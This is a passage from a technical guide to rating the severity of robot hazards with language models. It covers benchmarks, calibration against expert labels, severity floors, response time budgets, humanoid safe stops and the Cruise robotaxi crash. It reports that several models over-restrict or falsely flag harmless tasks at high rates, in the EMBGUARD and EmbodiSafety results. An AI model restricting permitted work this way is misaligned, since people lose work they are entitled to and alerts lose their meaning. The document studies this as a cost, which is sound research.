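| | Worker kneeling beneath the arm | Area empty |
|---|---|---|
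| What happens at 100 °C | The shoulder goes limp and the box hits the worker's head or neck | The shoulder goes limp and the box hits the floor |
| Severity | 3 | 0 |
| Time to limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Likelihood of a drop if nobody intervenes | High | High |

If the worker's head is 40 cm below the box, the box hits it at about 2.8 m/s, with the weight of the arm behind it. This could plausibly cause a lasting injury, so the rating is 3. If the worker stands beside the robot and only a hand might be under the box, the rating is at least 2, because the box could break the hand.

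The rating of 0 for the empty area could become wrong before the box falls. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 480 metres in five minutes, so someone from almost anywhere in the building could be under the box by then. The software therefore has to rate the event again whenever somebody approaches, or the robot has to keep people out of the area until it has put the box down.

### Recognising severe injuries in ASIMOV-2.0

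*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests from Google DeepMind of whether language models understand physical danger, though it doesn't use a rubric and a sensor record like these. Its text part has 319 short scenarios based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

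A language model wrote each scenario and a possible action, such as telling the grandmother. Another model criticised the draft, and the first revised it. Five people then answered four multiple-choice questions about each scenario:

1. Which injury is most likely?
2. How severe would it be?
3. Would the action remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged?
4. How severe would the most likely injury be after the action?

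The researchers dropped scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. Of the remaining 319, people rated the possible injury as severe in 139, moderate in 142, minor in 32 and absent in 6.

In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models from three companies: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the models chose the right type of injury in 92.3% of scenarios and scored 88.7% on recognising high severity. Jindal and colleagues list the second figure as recall, the share of severe cases that a model recognises, but also call it accuracy, so its meaning is not entirely clear. If it is recall, the models missed about 16 of the 139 severe cases on average, and the figure doesn't show how often they called a moderate injury severe.

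Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, mostly did worse. GPT-5 mini scored 19% lower than GPT-5 on high severity, and GPT-5 nano 17% lower. The models were also worse at judging actions. The best models scored 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on the severity remaining afterwards. A robot needs to be able to judge actions because setting the box down, for example, helps only if nobody's foot is in the way.

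The video part has 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds, which a video model generated from similar injury reports. Of these, 94 show a realistic injury and 193 are harmless but potentially confusing. Models recognised risks less well in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was smaller. The models also had to find the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average.

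A third part tests whether models respect a robot's physical limits. Each of 164 generated images comes with a rule, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and the model has to point to objects the robot can safely handle. In the main comparison, the models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. More reasoning before the answer lowered these rates, especially for smaller models, but no model's rate fell below 30%.

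The scores for text probably overstate how well a model would rate real events. Dropping the scenarios that people disagreed on removed many of the hard cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped create the test it was scored on. Most importantly, each scenario states the relevant facts in a sentence or two, but a model rating a robot's event record has to find them among the readings and may misread a number.

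### False alarms on harmless actions

A model that labels everything dangerous will catch every real danger, but it will also raise false alarms. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 329 real photographs taken in places such as homes and laboratories. Each photograph comes with an action that a robot is about to take, and the model must classify the action as risky or not.

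The scenes come in four kinds. In the simplest, the robot is about to water a plant that stands above a power strip. In the second, there are several hazards and the action sets off only one of them. In the third, the hazard is present but the robot avoids it, for instance by moving the power strip first. In the fourth, there is no power strip, so the same watering is harmless.

The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 58.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 83.3% of the harmless scenes. Since roughly half the scenes are harmless, it must have flagged nearly all the risky ones too, so it behaved much like a detector that flags everything. Four people who judged a sample of the photographs were right in 85.6% of cases, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.1 on the same sample.

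Choi and colleagues also trained two small models for this task on 15,100 pairs of generated images and actions. The larger one scored 54.3% on the real photographs. It raised fewer false alarms than the general models but was no more accurate than the best of them.

The general models also tended to report visually obvious dangers, such as fire, electricity and sharp edges, and to miss crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. This matters for robot arms because crushing is one of the main dangers of a heavy arm.

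A warning is more useful when it names the right hazard. Choi and colleagues gave warnings to other language models that had to choose a robot's next action in a simulator. When the warning gave the correct risk type and hazard, the models' choice matched a human plan in 90.4% of cases. This fell to 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. The rubric above therefore asks for the hazard as well as a number.

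Newer models do better on a related test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but they still restrict many harmless tasks. The test has 1,632 samples built from generated videos. The model receives a single image in 1,092 of them and a sequence of two to eight images in the other 540. It chooses a response, such as carrying on, carrying on with precautions, asking a question or refusing. For sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. A decision counts as correct only if the response, the explanation of the risk and the next step are all right.

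The table shows results for single images. "Missed" is the share of samples needing an intervention in which the model continued without one. "Needless" is the share of harmless tasks the model restricted.

| Model | Correct decisions | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

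The two 2026 models at the top restricted far fewer harmless tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, but missed somewhat more interventions. The small open model failed to intervene in nearly two-thirds of the cases that needed it. After Cui and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples, its miss rate on single images fell to 7.0%, while its rate of needless restrictions rose to 17.4%. On sequences, however, the trained model restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks.

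The labels seem fairly reliable. Three other experts relabelled 320 samples without seeing the original labels, and their agreement with each other was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the images are artificial, and part of the test can be solved without them. GPT-5.6 Sol made the correct decision in 32.3% of single-image cases when given only the instruction, compared with 50.3% when also given the image.

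Earlier images in a sequence helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot. Its score fell from 57.4% to 43.1% without them, and almost as far when they were in the wrong order. Weaker models gained little from the earlier images.

### When the same object is dangerous in one place but not in another

In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested using context to rate risk on a real robot patrolling corridors and a kitchen. One program described the camera image in words. GPT-4 then gave the scene a risk score from 0 to 10, taking into account how severe the hazard was, how soon someone had to act, and whether the robot could deal with it alone. Scores of 0 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The robot sounded an alarm only for medium and high scores.

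The system gave the same knife a low score in the kitchen during cooking and a high score in a corridor. Across more than 60 runs, it identified hazards correctly in 80% of cases, compared with 70% for a version that always gave the same object the same rating. With so few runs, chance could explain this difference. Oza and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer comparison would use a simple rule such as "kitchen low, corridor high", which needs no language model.

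The study also shows how easily severity and likelihood get mixed up. It assigns the kitchen knife a low severity, but the room affects the chance that somebody gets hurt, not how deeply the knife cuts. If a child grabbed the knife, the harm would be severe in either room. A smaller flaw is that a score of 4.5 falls in none of the bands.

Oza and colleagues report that the same input produced the same rating each time, but they give no figures and warn that a new version of the model might answer differently. A company can check repeatability by submitting each record ten times and counting how often the rating changes. It should also change the order of the rows, since reordering a list of objects was enough to reverse a model's verdict in the driving study by Elhafsi and colleagues.

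### How closely models agree with safety engineers

The most direct comparison with experts comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from real projects in which certified safety engineers had rated hazards under ISO 26262. In every case, the car accelerates or applies torque without being told to, but details such as speed, weather, road layout and who is nearby vary. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

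Nine language models rated the test cases after receiving three similar examples with the experts' answers. Wu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones and has a maximum of 1.

| Rating | Best macro-F1 of any model |
|---|---|
| Severity | 0.51 |
| Exposure | 0.32 |
| Controllability | 0.22 |
| Final level (ASIL) | 0.26 |

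The models rated severity more accurately than anything else they rated, which supports asking a model for severity alone, but a score of 0.51 is still far from expert level. They were very good at naming who was at risk, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00, but much worse at explaining how the situation would lead to harm, where the best score was 0.20. A report on the arm could therefore correctly name the kneeling worker and still be wrong about what would happen to them.

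Asking the models to reason step by step made their severity ratings worse and more often too low. Among cases that the engineers had placed at levels A to C, the models wrongly put 14.9% at QM without the written reasoning and 41.0% with it. For cases at level C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. In the ASIMOV test of physical limits, by contrast, more reasoning helped, so engineers should test their own cases with and without it.

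Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's share of correct final levels from 24% to 53%, the highest of all, but lowered its macro-F1 for severity from 0.51 to 0.24. Accuracy probably rose because QM is very common in the data, so a model that rates more cases as harmless is right more often.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes LASAR, a tool in which a language model suggests severity, exposure and controllability ratings to a safety engineer and gives reasons for them. The researchers remain sceptical that models can reason about these factors. The results from Wu and colleagues give some support to that doubt, though LASAR leaves the decision to the engineer.

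The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes how language models sorted 19,161 near-miss and hazard reports from eight shipping companies. Maritime experts labelled a random sample of 200 for comparison. A small model given no examples identified at least one cause that matched an expert's in about half the reports. A much larger model, given expert-labelled examples and extra text from the reports, did so in between 83% and 94%.

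That measure is lenient because one matching cause is enough, however many others are wrong, and it covers causes rather than severity. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics says a possible next step is to check the most dangerous events against expert judgement. It also found that only 14% of the records described the worst that could have happened. Without that information, people and models have little basis for rating severity, so a robot's event record should state what is above, below and beside the load.

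None of these studies gave a model a robot's sensor readings and compared its severity ratings with those of experts. Their inputs were written scenarios, images, video or lists of driving conditions. It is therefore unknown how well models would rate a record like the overheating arm's, so a company has to test this itself.

### Calibrating the ratings against expert labels

Calibration here means finding out how a model's ratings correspond to expert judgement and adjusting the response accordingly. Several experts first use the rubric to rate the same event records separately, and then the model rates those records. The experts' disagreements should stay in the data, because the monitor will also encounter events that experts disagree on.

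A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which both give the same rating, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The table compares two hypothetical models on 200 records, 40 of which experts rated as severe.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe events rated severe | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Other events rated severe | 24 of 160 | 4 of 160 |
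| Agreement with experts | 86% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Both models' ratings match the experts' equally often, but model B underrates 24 severe events and model A only 4. Kappa is higher for model A, but it doesn't show whether either model tends to rate events too high or too low. A company should therefore count overrated and underrated events separately.

Underrating an event is usually much worse than overrating it. If the model rates a harmless event as severe, a worker spends a minute checking and finds the mistake, but if it rates a severe event as minor, the alert may never reach anyone and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. If one underrated event is as bad as 50 overrated ones, model A's errors are as bad as 4 × 50 + 24 = 224 overrated events, and model B's are as bad as 24 × 50 + 4 = 1,204.

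The robot can use the same ratio to decide when to treat an event as severe. If p is the probability that the event is severe, ignoring it has an expected loss of 50 × p, and responding to it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Responding has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If experts rated 6% of the events that the model rated moderate as severe, that is above the threshold, so the robot should respond to a moderate rating as if it were severe.

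The ratio of 50 is a judgement. If it were 10,000, the robot would rate almost everything as severe, and workers would soon stop checking. The test records should contain severe events in about the same proportion as real alerts do. If engineers add severe cases to get a large enough sample, they have to correct for the higher proportion before calculating p.

A small test can't show much about how reliably a model recognises severe events. Even if the model recognised all 40 severe events in the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Calibration is also no longer valid once the model, the rubric or the format of the record changes.

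### A severity floor that the model cannot lower

Because the model may underrate a severe event, fixed rules can set a minimum rating, or floor:

final rating = the higher of the floor and the model's rating

For the example arm, the minimum rating could be 3 whenever the gripper holds more than 2 kg at least half a metre above the floor and a person is within one metre. Ordinary code checks these conditions. The model can raise the rating, for instance because the box contains acid, but cannot lower it. The rating stays at 3 even if a misleading label on the box causes the model to classify the event as harmless.

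The cost is that the model can no longer dismiss false alarms to which the floor applies. In the calculation at the start, the monitor raised 28.8 false alarms a shift, and a second check discarded 99% of them but also 5% of the real alerts. Suppose that the floor applies to 10% of the false alarms and 80% of the real dangers, because real dangers more often involve a person near a load:

| | Without the floor | With the floor |
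|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach a worker, per shift | 0.29 | 2.88 + 25.92 × 0.01 = 3.1 |
| Dangerous events missed by the detector or the check | 9.8% | 1 − 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 6.0% |

The worker gets about eleven times as many false alarms, but three a shift is still bearable. Missed events fall from about one in ten to one in seventeen. Most of the remaining misses are events the detector didn't flag, and no floor on the rating can fix those because only events that raise an alert are rated.

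The result depends on how narrow the rule is. If the floor applied whenever anyone was in the hall, it might cover 90% of the false alarms, and the worker would again get about 26 a shift. Engineers can run a proposed rule on old records to count how often it would have applied.

A model that is allowed to raise ratings may also raise them too often. If it raised half of all harmless events to 3, a 3 would soon mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted harmless tasks in single images at close to that rate. Workers should therefore record whether each raised rating was justified. The display should show the floor and the model's rating separately, so that workers know which one caused the alert.

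The floor also depends on the sensors that detect people, so the code should count people as absent only when a working sensor has recently covered the whole area. Otherwise, it should keep the floor at 3.

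## From alert to action in time

A severity rating helps only if the robot still has time to act on it. All the steps from the first sensor reading to the end of the response must together take less time than the danger takes to cause harm.

### The time budget

The table compares two dangers described earlier. In one, the example arm's gripper is stuck under a shelf, and its shoulder motor will heat from 80 °C to the cut-off at 100 °C in 40 seconds. In the other, a person is at the calculated separation distance of 1.09 metres, and the robot and the person are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 m/s.

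| Step | Stuck gripper | Approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and detection | 5 s | 0.1 s, including the decision |
| Rating by a language model | 2 s | 2 s |
| Decision | 0.1 s | |
| Response | 20 s to free the gripper and set the box down | 0.3 s to stop |
| Total | About 27 s | 2.4 s |
| Time available | 40 s | About 0.4 s |

With the stuck gripper, the robot can wait 2 seconds for the language model and still finish 13 seconds early. With the approaching person, the same wait is dangerous because both would keep moving during it. This would add 2 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 5.2 metres to the required separation distance, raising it from 1.09 to 6.29 metres. The robot should therefore stop for the person immediately, and the model can help decide afterwards whether it is safe to continue.

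Published delay figures often leave out part of this time budget. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring detection from the moment the hazard begins, as judged by someone outside the system, to the first alert that allows a response. Many papers report only how long the software takes to calculate a score. *Foresight* (2026), for example, presents a failure detector that uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. The detector takes less than 1 ms, but the world model takes 183 ms to prepare the detector's input, even on a data-centre chip. The software also runs only once every 16 control steps. If a robot takes 20 steps a second, a failure that begins just after one check can't be detected until the next check 0.8 seconds later.

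*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a monitor may take so long to diagnose a problem that it fails to prevent a collision. A monitor can respond faster if it diagnoses less, for instance by returning the robot to an earlier position without working out what went wrong.

### How AESOP keeps escape routes open

Another solution is to combine a fast detector with a slow language model and have the robot move cautiously while it waits for the answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, developed an early system of this kind for drones. They named it AESOP, after the author of "The Tortoise and the Hare". It works as follows:

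1. Before the flight, software describes the objects in images from normal flights. A small language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The drone stores these embeddings.
2. During the flight, the drone's own computer does the same with new images, about 20 times a second. The anomaly score is high if the new embedding differs from even the most similar stored ones.
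3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the drone raises an alert. In most of the tests, the researchers chose the threshold so that 95% of the normal observations fell below it.
4. A larger language model receives the description and a list of possible responses, such as landing in a field. It decides whether the drone should carry on or which response it should choose.
5. Until the answer arrives, a planner allows only movements that keep all these responses possible.
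6. The drone carries out the chosen response or resumes its flight.

The planner in step 5 continuously updates a route to the goal and one to each refuge. The routes to the refuges must stay identical for as long as the language model may take to answer, so that the drone can still reach whichever destination the model chooses. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which something dangerous appeared at a random moment. With AESOP, the drone always reached the refuge that the language model had chosen. An earlier planner that kept several routes open but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. This comparison measures the effect of the planning, not whether the language model chose the right refuge.

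The researchers tested the model's judgement separately on written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. But on the real drone's hardware, it took an average of 19 seconds to answer over the network. The drone therefore used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered in 3.1 seconds. That model was less accurate in the written test, calling for a response to 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones.

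On the real drone, the system waited briefly and then ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. When another drone occupied the landing site, the system chose the alternative site. When both sites were occupied, it flew the drone to a holding zone and hovered there. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the system would fail.

The fast detector also has weaknesses. In a simulated car, its most accurate version caught 95% of anomalies and wrongly flagged 5% of normal observations, but only when the researchers corrected the descriptions of the scene. With uncorrected descriptions, its accuracy was about 70%. A 5% false alarm rate is also high. At 20 observations a second, it would produce an average of one false alarm a second, so the drone could spend much of its flight waiting.

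### What if the answer comes late?

AESOP guarantees that the drone can reach the chosen refuge only if the language model answers within a known time limit. To set this limit, Sinha and colleagues sent the model 500 queries and chose 4.3 seconds, which 95% of the answers met. No answer exceeded the limit during their flights. But if one answer in 20 is late, the chance of at least one late answer in 20 alerts is 64%.

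Raising the limit makes late answers rarer, but the drone then has to slow down more or plan further ahead. No limit is long enough if the network fails completely, so the robot needs a default response for when time runs out. Sinha and colleagues leave this to future research, but the response can be simple. The example arm could set the box down if the model has not answered within 5 seconds, which at worst would interrupt its work unnecessarily.

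### HD-Guard and hazards in the home

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to household robots. Their detector, HD-Guard, uses a small vision-language model to classify camera images as green, yellow or red. On green, the robot carries on and the software checks one image a second. Red stops the robot immediately. Yellow raises the rate to five images a second and sends the latest images to a larger model, which reasons about what could happen. If the small model classifies an image as red in the meantime, the robot stops without waiting for the larger model's answer.

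The researchers tested HD-Guard on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of robots doing something dangerous. For each video, people marked when the dangerous action began, when the harm became unavoidable and when it occurred. The researchers set the deadline for a useful alert at 200 ms before the harm became unavoidable.

| When HD-Guard raised the alert | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Before the dangerous action began | 25% |
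| After it began and before the deadline | 15% |
| In the last 200 ms before the harm became unavoidable | 12% |
| After that, but before the harm occurred | 16% |
| After the harm occurred, or never | 32% |

HD-Guard raised an alert at some point in 87% of the videos, so in roughly one video in five the alert must have come after the harm. Even the 15% in the second row may be too high for some robots. The example robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, twice as long as the deadline allows. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the models that Pu and colleagues tested individually, met the deadline in 22% of the videos but raised the alert too early in 54%.

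HD-Guard's average delay was 3.10 seconds, half that of a larger model that processed the video by itself. But the small model alone took 3.07 seconds, far longer than the roughly 0.05 seconds AESOP's detector needs. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard tends to warn 2.4 seconds early, which offsets most of the delay. But that figure is an average, and they also write that hazards in changing surroundings typically unfold within one second. All the videos contained a hazard, so the test doesn't measure how often HD-Guard would interrupt ordinary housework.

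### Using the language model only at the design stage

A robot doesn't have to wait for a language model if the model does its work beforehand. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help turn the text of ISO 13849, the machinery safety standard, into a rule that software can check. The rule requires the distance to a person to exceed the highest approach speed times the system's delay, plus 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Engineers verify the rule, and ordinary code applies it while the robot works.

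The code runs on two identical small computers beside the robot. They process the camera images independently and monitor each other. Huang and colleagues measured the delay from image to stop signal in three scenes, over 10,000 cycles. The delay averaged 35–40 ms. The longest was 58 ms, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves about 9 cm. The robot then needs more time to brake.

The researchers also caused faults on purpose. The system detected a frozen AI processor after 2 ms and a power problem after 38 ms. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time. After a serious fault, a computer needed about 40 seconds to restart, during which the other computer had to run without a backup.

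Despite the title, nobody has certified the system, and Huang and colleagues describe it only as a practical path toward meeting the standard. They report how fast it responds but not how often it fails to recognise a person. If both computers run the same recognition software, they will probably overlook the same people. The longest delay seen in a test is also not a proven maximum.

The design works only for dangers that engineers can express as a rule in advance. Huang and colleagues also tested more complex tasks, such as recognising dangerous behaviour, but on a separate workstation. The average score was 0.75 for behaviour and 0.68 for unusual objects, where guessing would score 0.5. A fixed rule is therefore clearly better for monitoring distance to a person, while a language model is more useful for dangers that develop more slowly and that nobody has written a rule for.

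### Choosing a response

The best response depends on what the robot is doing. The table shows how five responses would work for the overheating arm holding a box beside a worker.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong | Effect on the overheating arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Someone is nearby but not yet close | The danger may not depend on speed | None, because the arm is already still |
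| Hold position | The robot is waiting for more information | Holding takes power and can keep a person trapped | The motor keeps heating |
| Protective stop | A collision is imminent | The robot may fall or drop its load | The box may fall if the stop cuts motor power |
| Retreat to a safe state | There is enough time and a clear path | The movement itself can hurt someone | The robot sets the box down |
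| Call a person | The robot can't solve the problem | Help may take minutes | Useful with five minutes left, but not with 40 seconds |

Retreating is the arm's best response as long as nobody's foot is under the box. But the robot needs a working sensor that covers the area it moves into, which is why a self-driving car can cause harm by pulling over, as one of Cruise's cars did.

The software can compare the time each response takes with the time left. If the motor of the stuck arm will reach its limit in 10 seconds, the robot can't finish setting the box down, so it should lower the box as far as possible and warn the worker to step back.

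*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, points out that stopping a robot partway through an action can create new risks. It recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points during a task and checking whether it then does what the engineers planned. Random timing matters because a test at the start of a task wouldn't show what happens when the robot has a box halfway over the edge of a shelf.

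### When cutting the power is dangerous

Most industrial machines become safe when they lose power, but a drone in flight becomes dangerous. If its motors stop at a height of 20 metres, it hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 70 km/h. Hovering uses power, so it is a safe state only until the battery runs low. After that, the drone has to land, and it must start early enough to reach a clear area.

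A walking humanoid falls when it loses power, but safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid's safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires working motors, sensors and software.

Braking too hard can also knock a humanoid over. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish its step before it can stop, so its stopping time depends on when in the stride the command arrives.

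Ding and colleagues at Siemens set up a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain (a row of light beams that detects anyone crossing it) on the open side. Detecting a person, processing the signal and sending it by radio took at most about 100 ms. Receiving it took up to 20 ms, and stopping the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so the researchers give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That figure assumes a normal radio delay. If the message takes the full 192 ms the system allows, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, and a person can walk 2 metres in that time.

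Engineers can use existing standards to assess the components that detect people, but the humanoid's stop is harder to assess. In a conventional emergency stop that Siemens uses for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, and they fail dangerously about once in 700 million hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the humanoid, because its stop depends on the manufacturer's balancing software.

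Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network on thousands of simulated stops to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely at a given moment. In a test with five recorded runs of a real G1 robot, the network correctly identified 94% of the states from which a stop would fail and 70% of those from which it would succeed. A robot could use the warnings to stop while it still can safely, but it would also stop unnecessarily quite often.

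Sun and colleagues claim that a stricter setting, which caught over 99% of the unsafe states in simulation, meets the requirements for SIL 2, a reliability level defined in safety standards. That seems too optimistic, because accuracy in simulated states does not establish how often the whole system would fail in real use, and the same setting misjudged 38% of the safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this monitor, write that it does not on its own provide the evidence needed for certification.

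When a humanoid can no longer stop upright, a controlled fall may be the better option. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that chooses between stopping upright and a controlled fall. In simulation, the robot came to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. It failed to do so from about 6,500, so people still need to keep their distance.

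No published ISO standard specifically covers what happens when humanoids lose their stability, but Mint reported in July 2026 that an ISO expert panel was examining the problem and expected to publish a standard by mid-2028. For now, manufacturers are choosing their own solutions. The founder of Neura Robotics says the company's 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling sideways. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases so they don't have to balance.

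### How people respond to many alerts

With the severity floor, the example monitor sends workers about three false alarms per robot in each 8-hour shift. A person supervising 50 robots would get about 155, or one every three minutes. If each takes a minute to check, the supervisor spends about a third of the shift on false alarms, so roughly one in three real alerts arrives during one of these checks. Even a short wait can be too long if a motor will reach its limit in 40 seconds.

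People may also respond more slowly because they expect the next alert to be false. Researchers have studied this effect, called alarm fatigue, mostly in hospitals. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues analysed 210 hours of video of nurses and patients for *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to a new alarm.

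The study doesn't prove that the false alarms caused the delay. A nurse with many alarms may have had more to do, or may have known that a patient's sensor was loose. Robot supervisors may also behave differently from nurses. Still, the result fits the ROS developer's account of ignored warnings.

When a robot must respond quickly, it is safest if the response doesn't depend on a person. The robot can announce that it will set the box down in 10 seconds unless someone cancels. If the supervisor is busy, the robot still sets the box down in time. The supervisor should have to give a reason for cancelling, because someone used to false alarms may cancel a real one out of habit.

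Companies should also record how often nobody responds to an alert. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting missed detections, failed handovers to people, and unnecessary interventions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that frequent interventions can show that safety margins are shrinking, even if no single event is serious.

### When the monitor or its network fails

A crashed monitor raises no alerts, so the robot has to respond by itself when the monitor's regular messages stop.

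Ding and colleagues tested this with their humanoid by interrupting its connection in four ways, three times each. The methods included switching off the radio access point and disconnecting an antenna. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%.

If the robot waits only briefly before assuming that the connection is lost, every weak radio signal stops it, but if it waits longer, it keeps moving without supervision. Ding and colleagues could choose a short wait because their robot never left the range of one access point. A warehouse robot that moves between several access points will have longer interruptions, so it has to drive more slowly or rely more on its own sensors.

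A network failure can also affect a whole fleet at once. If all 50 robots respond by stopping where they are, some may block an exit or stand in the path of a forklift. Each robot should therefore store the location of a nearby safe place to wait and be able to reach it without the network. Robots shouldn't resume work as soon as the connection returns, because someone may have entered the area to fix them. In the Siemens workspace, a person has to confirm that the area is clear before the humanoid moves again after a stop. A fleet of 50 robots would need 50 confirmations, and a supervisor in a hurry may not check every area.

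## Accidents in which the warning signs were missed or misread

Some of the most detailed public records of accidents with embodied AI concern self-driving cars. For two of the three crashes below, neither of which began with a broken sensor, the records show what the sensors measured and what the software did next, to a fraction of a second.

### The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road. The impact threw her in front of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

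In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the timeline from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the other car that could lead to a collision, but it had no step for checking whether two other road users might collide. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's camera. The software then lost track of her and recognised her only intermittently.

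The pedestrian entered the Cruise robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 metres ahead of the car. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the software sent the brake command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 30 km/h. It braked only because Cruise had programmed it to treat any unidentified object in its path as a possible pedestrian.

The table shows what happened from the impact onwards.

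| Time after impact | Signal | How the software interpreted it | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Contact at the front bumper | Side collision | Braked hard and stopped at 1.78 s |
| 1.83 s | No new signal | Side collision, so the car should clear the lane | Started to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spun at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving | Loss of traction | Kept going |
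| 5.8 s | Wheel slip | The car could no longer move accurately | Entered a degraded mode and slowed gradually |
| 8.8 s | | | Came to rest after dragging the woman 6 metres (20 feet) |

The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. It detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under the car.

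The car moved again because its software had misclassified the impact. The software inferred where the impact had occurred from the woman's tracked position just before contact. She was then so close that the car's own body blocked much of the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covers the software of 950 cars, says that the software could in some cases pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was. The software chose between the two based on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. In this crash, it "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". Cruise adds that an error in the car's map contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

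Cruise says that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. But the company also says the defect could occur after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", whereas Koopman finds that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet at first. If he is right, a correction designed only for people on the ground might not work for someone who lands on the bonnet. Cruise's description of the update is too brief to show whether it covers that case.

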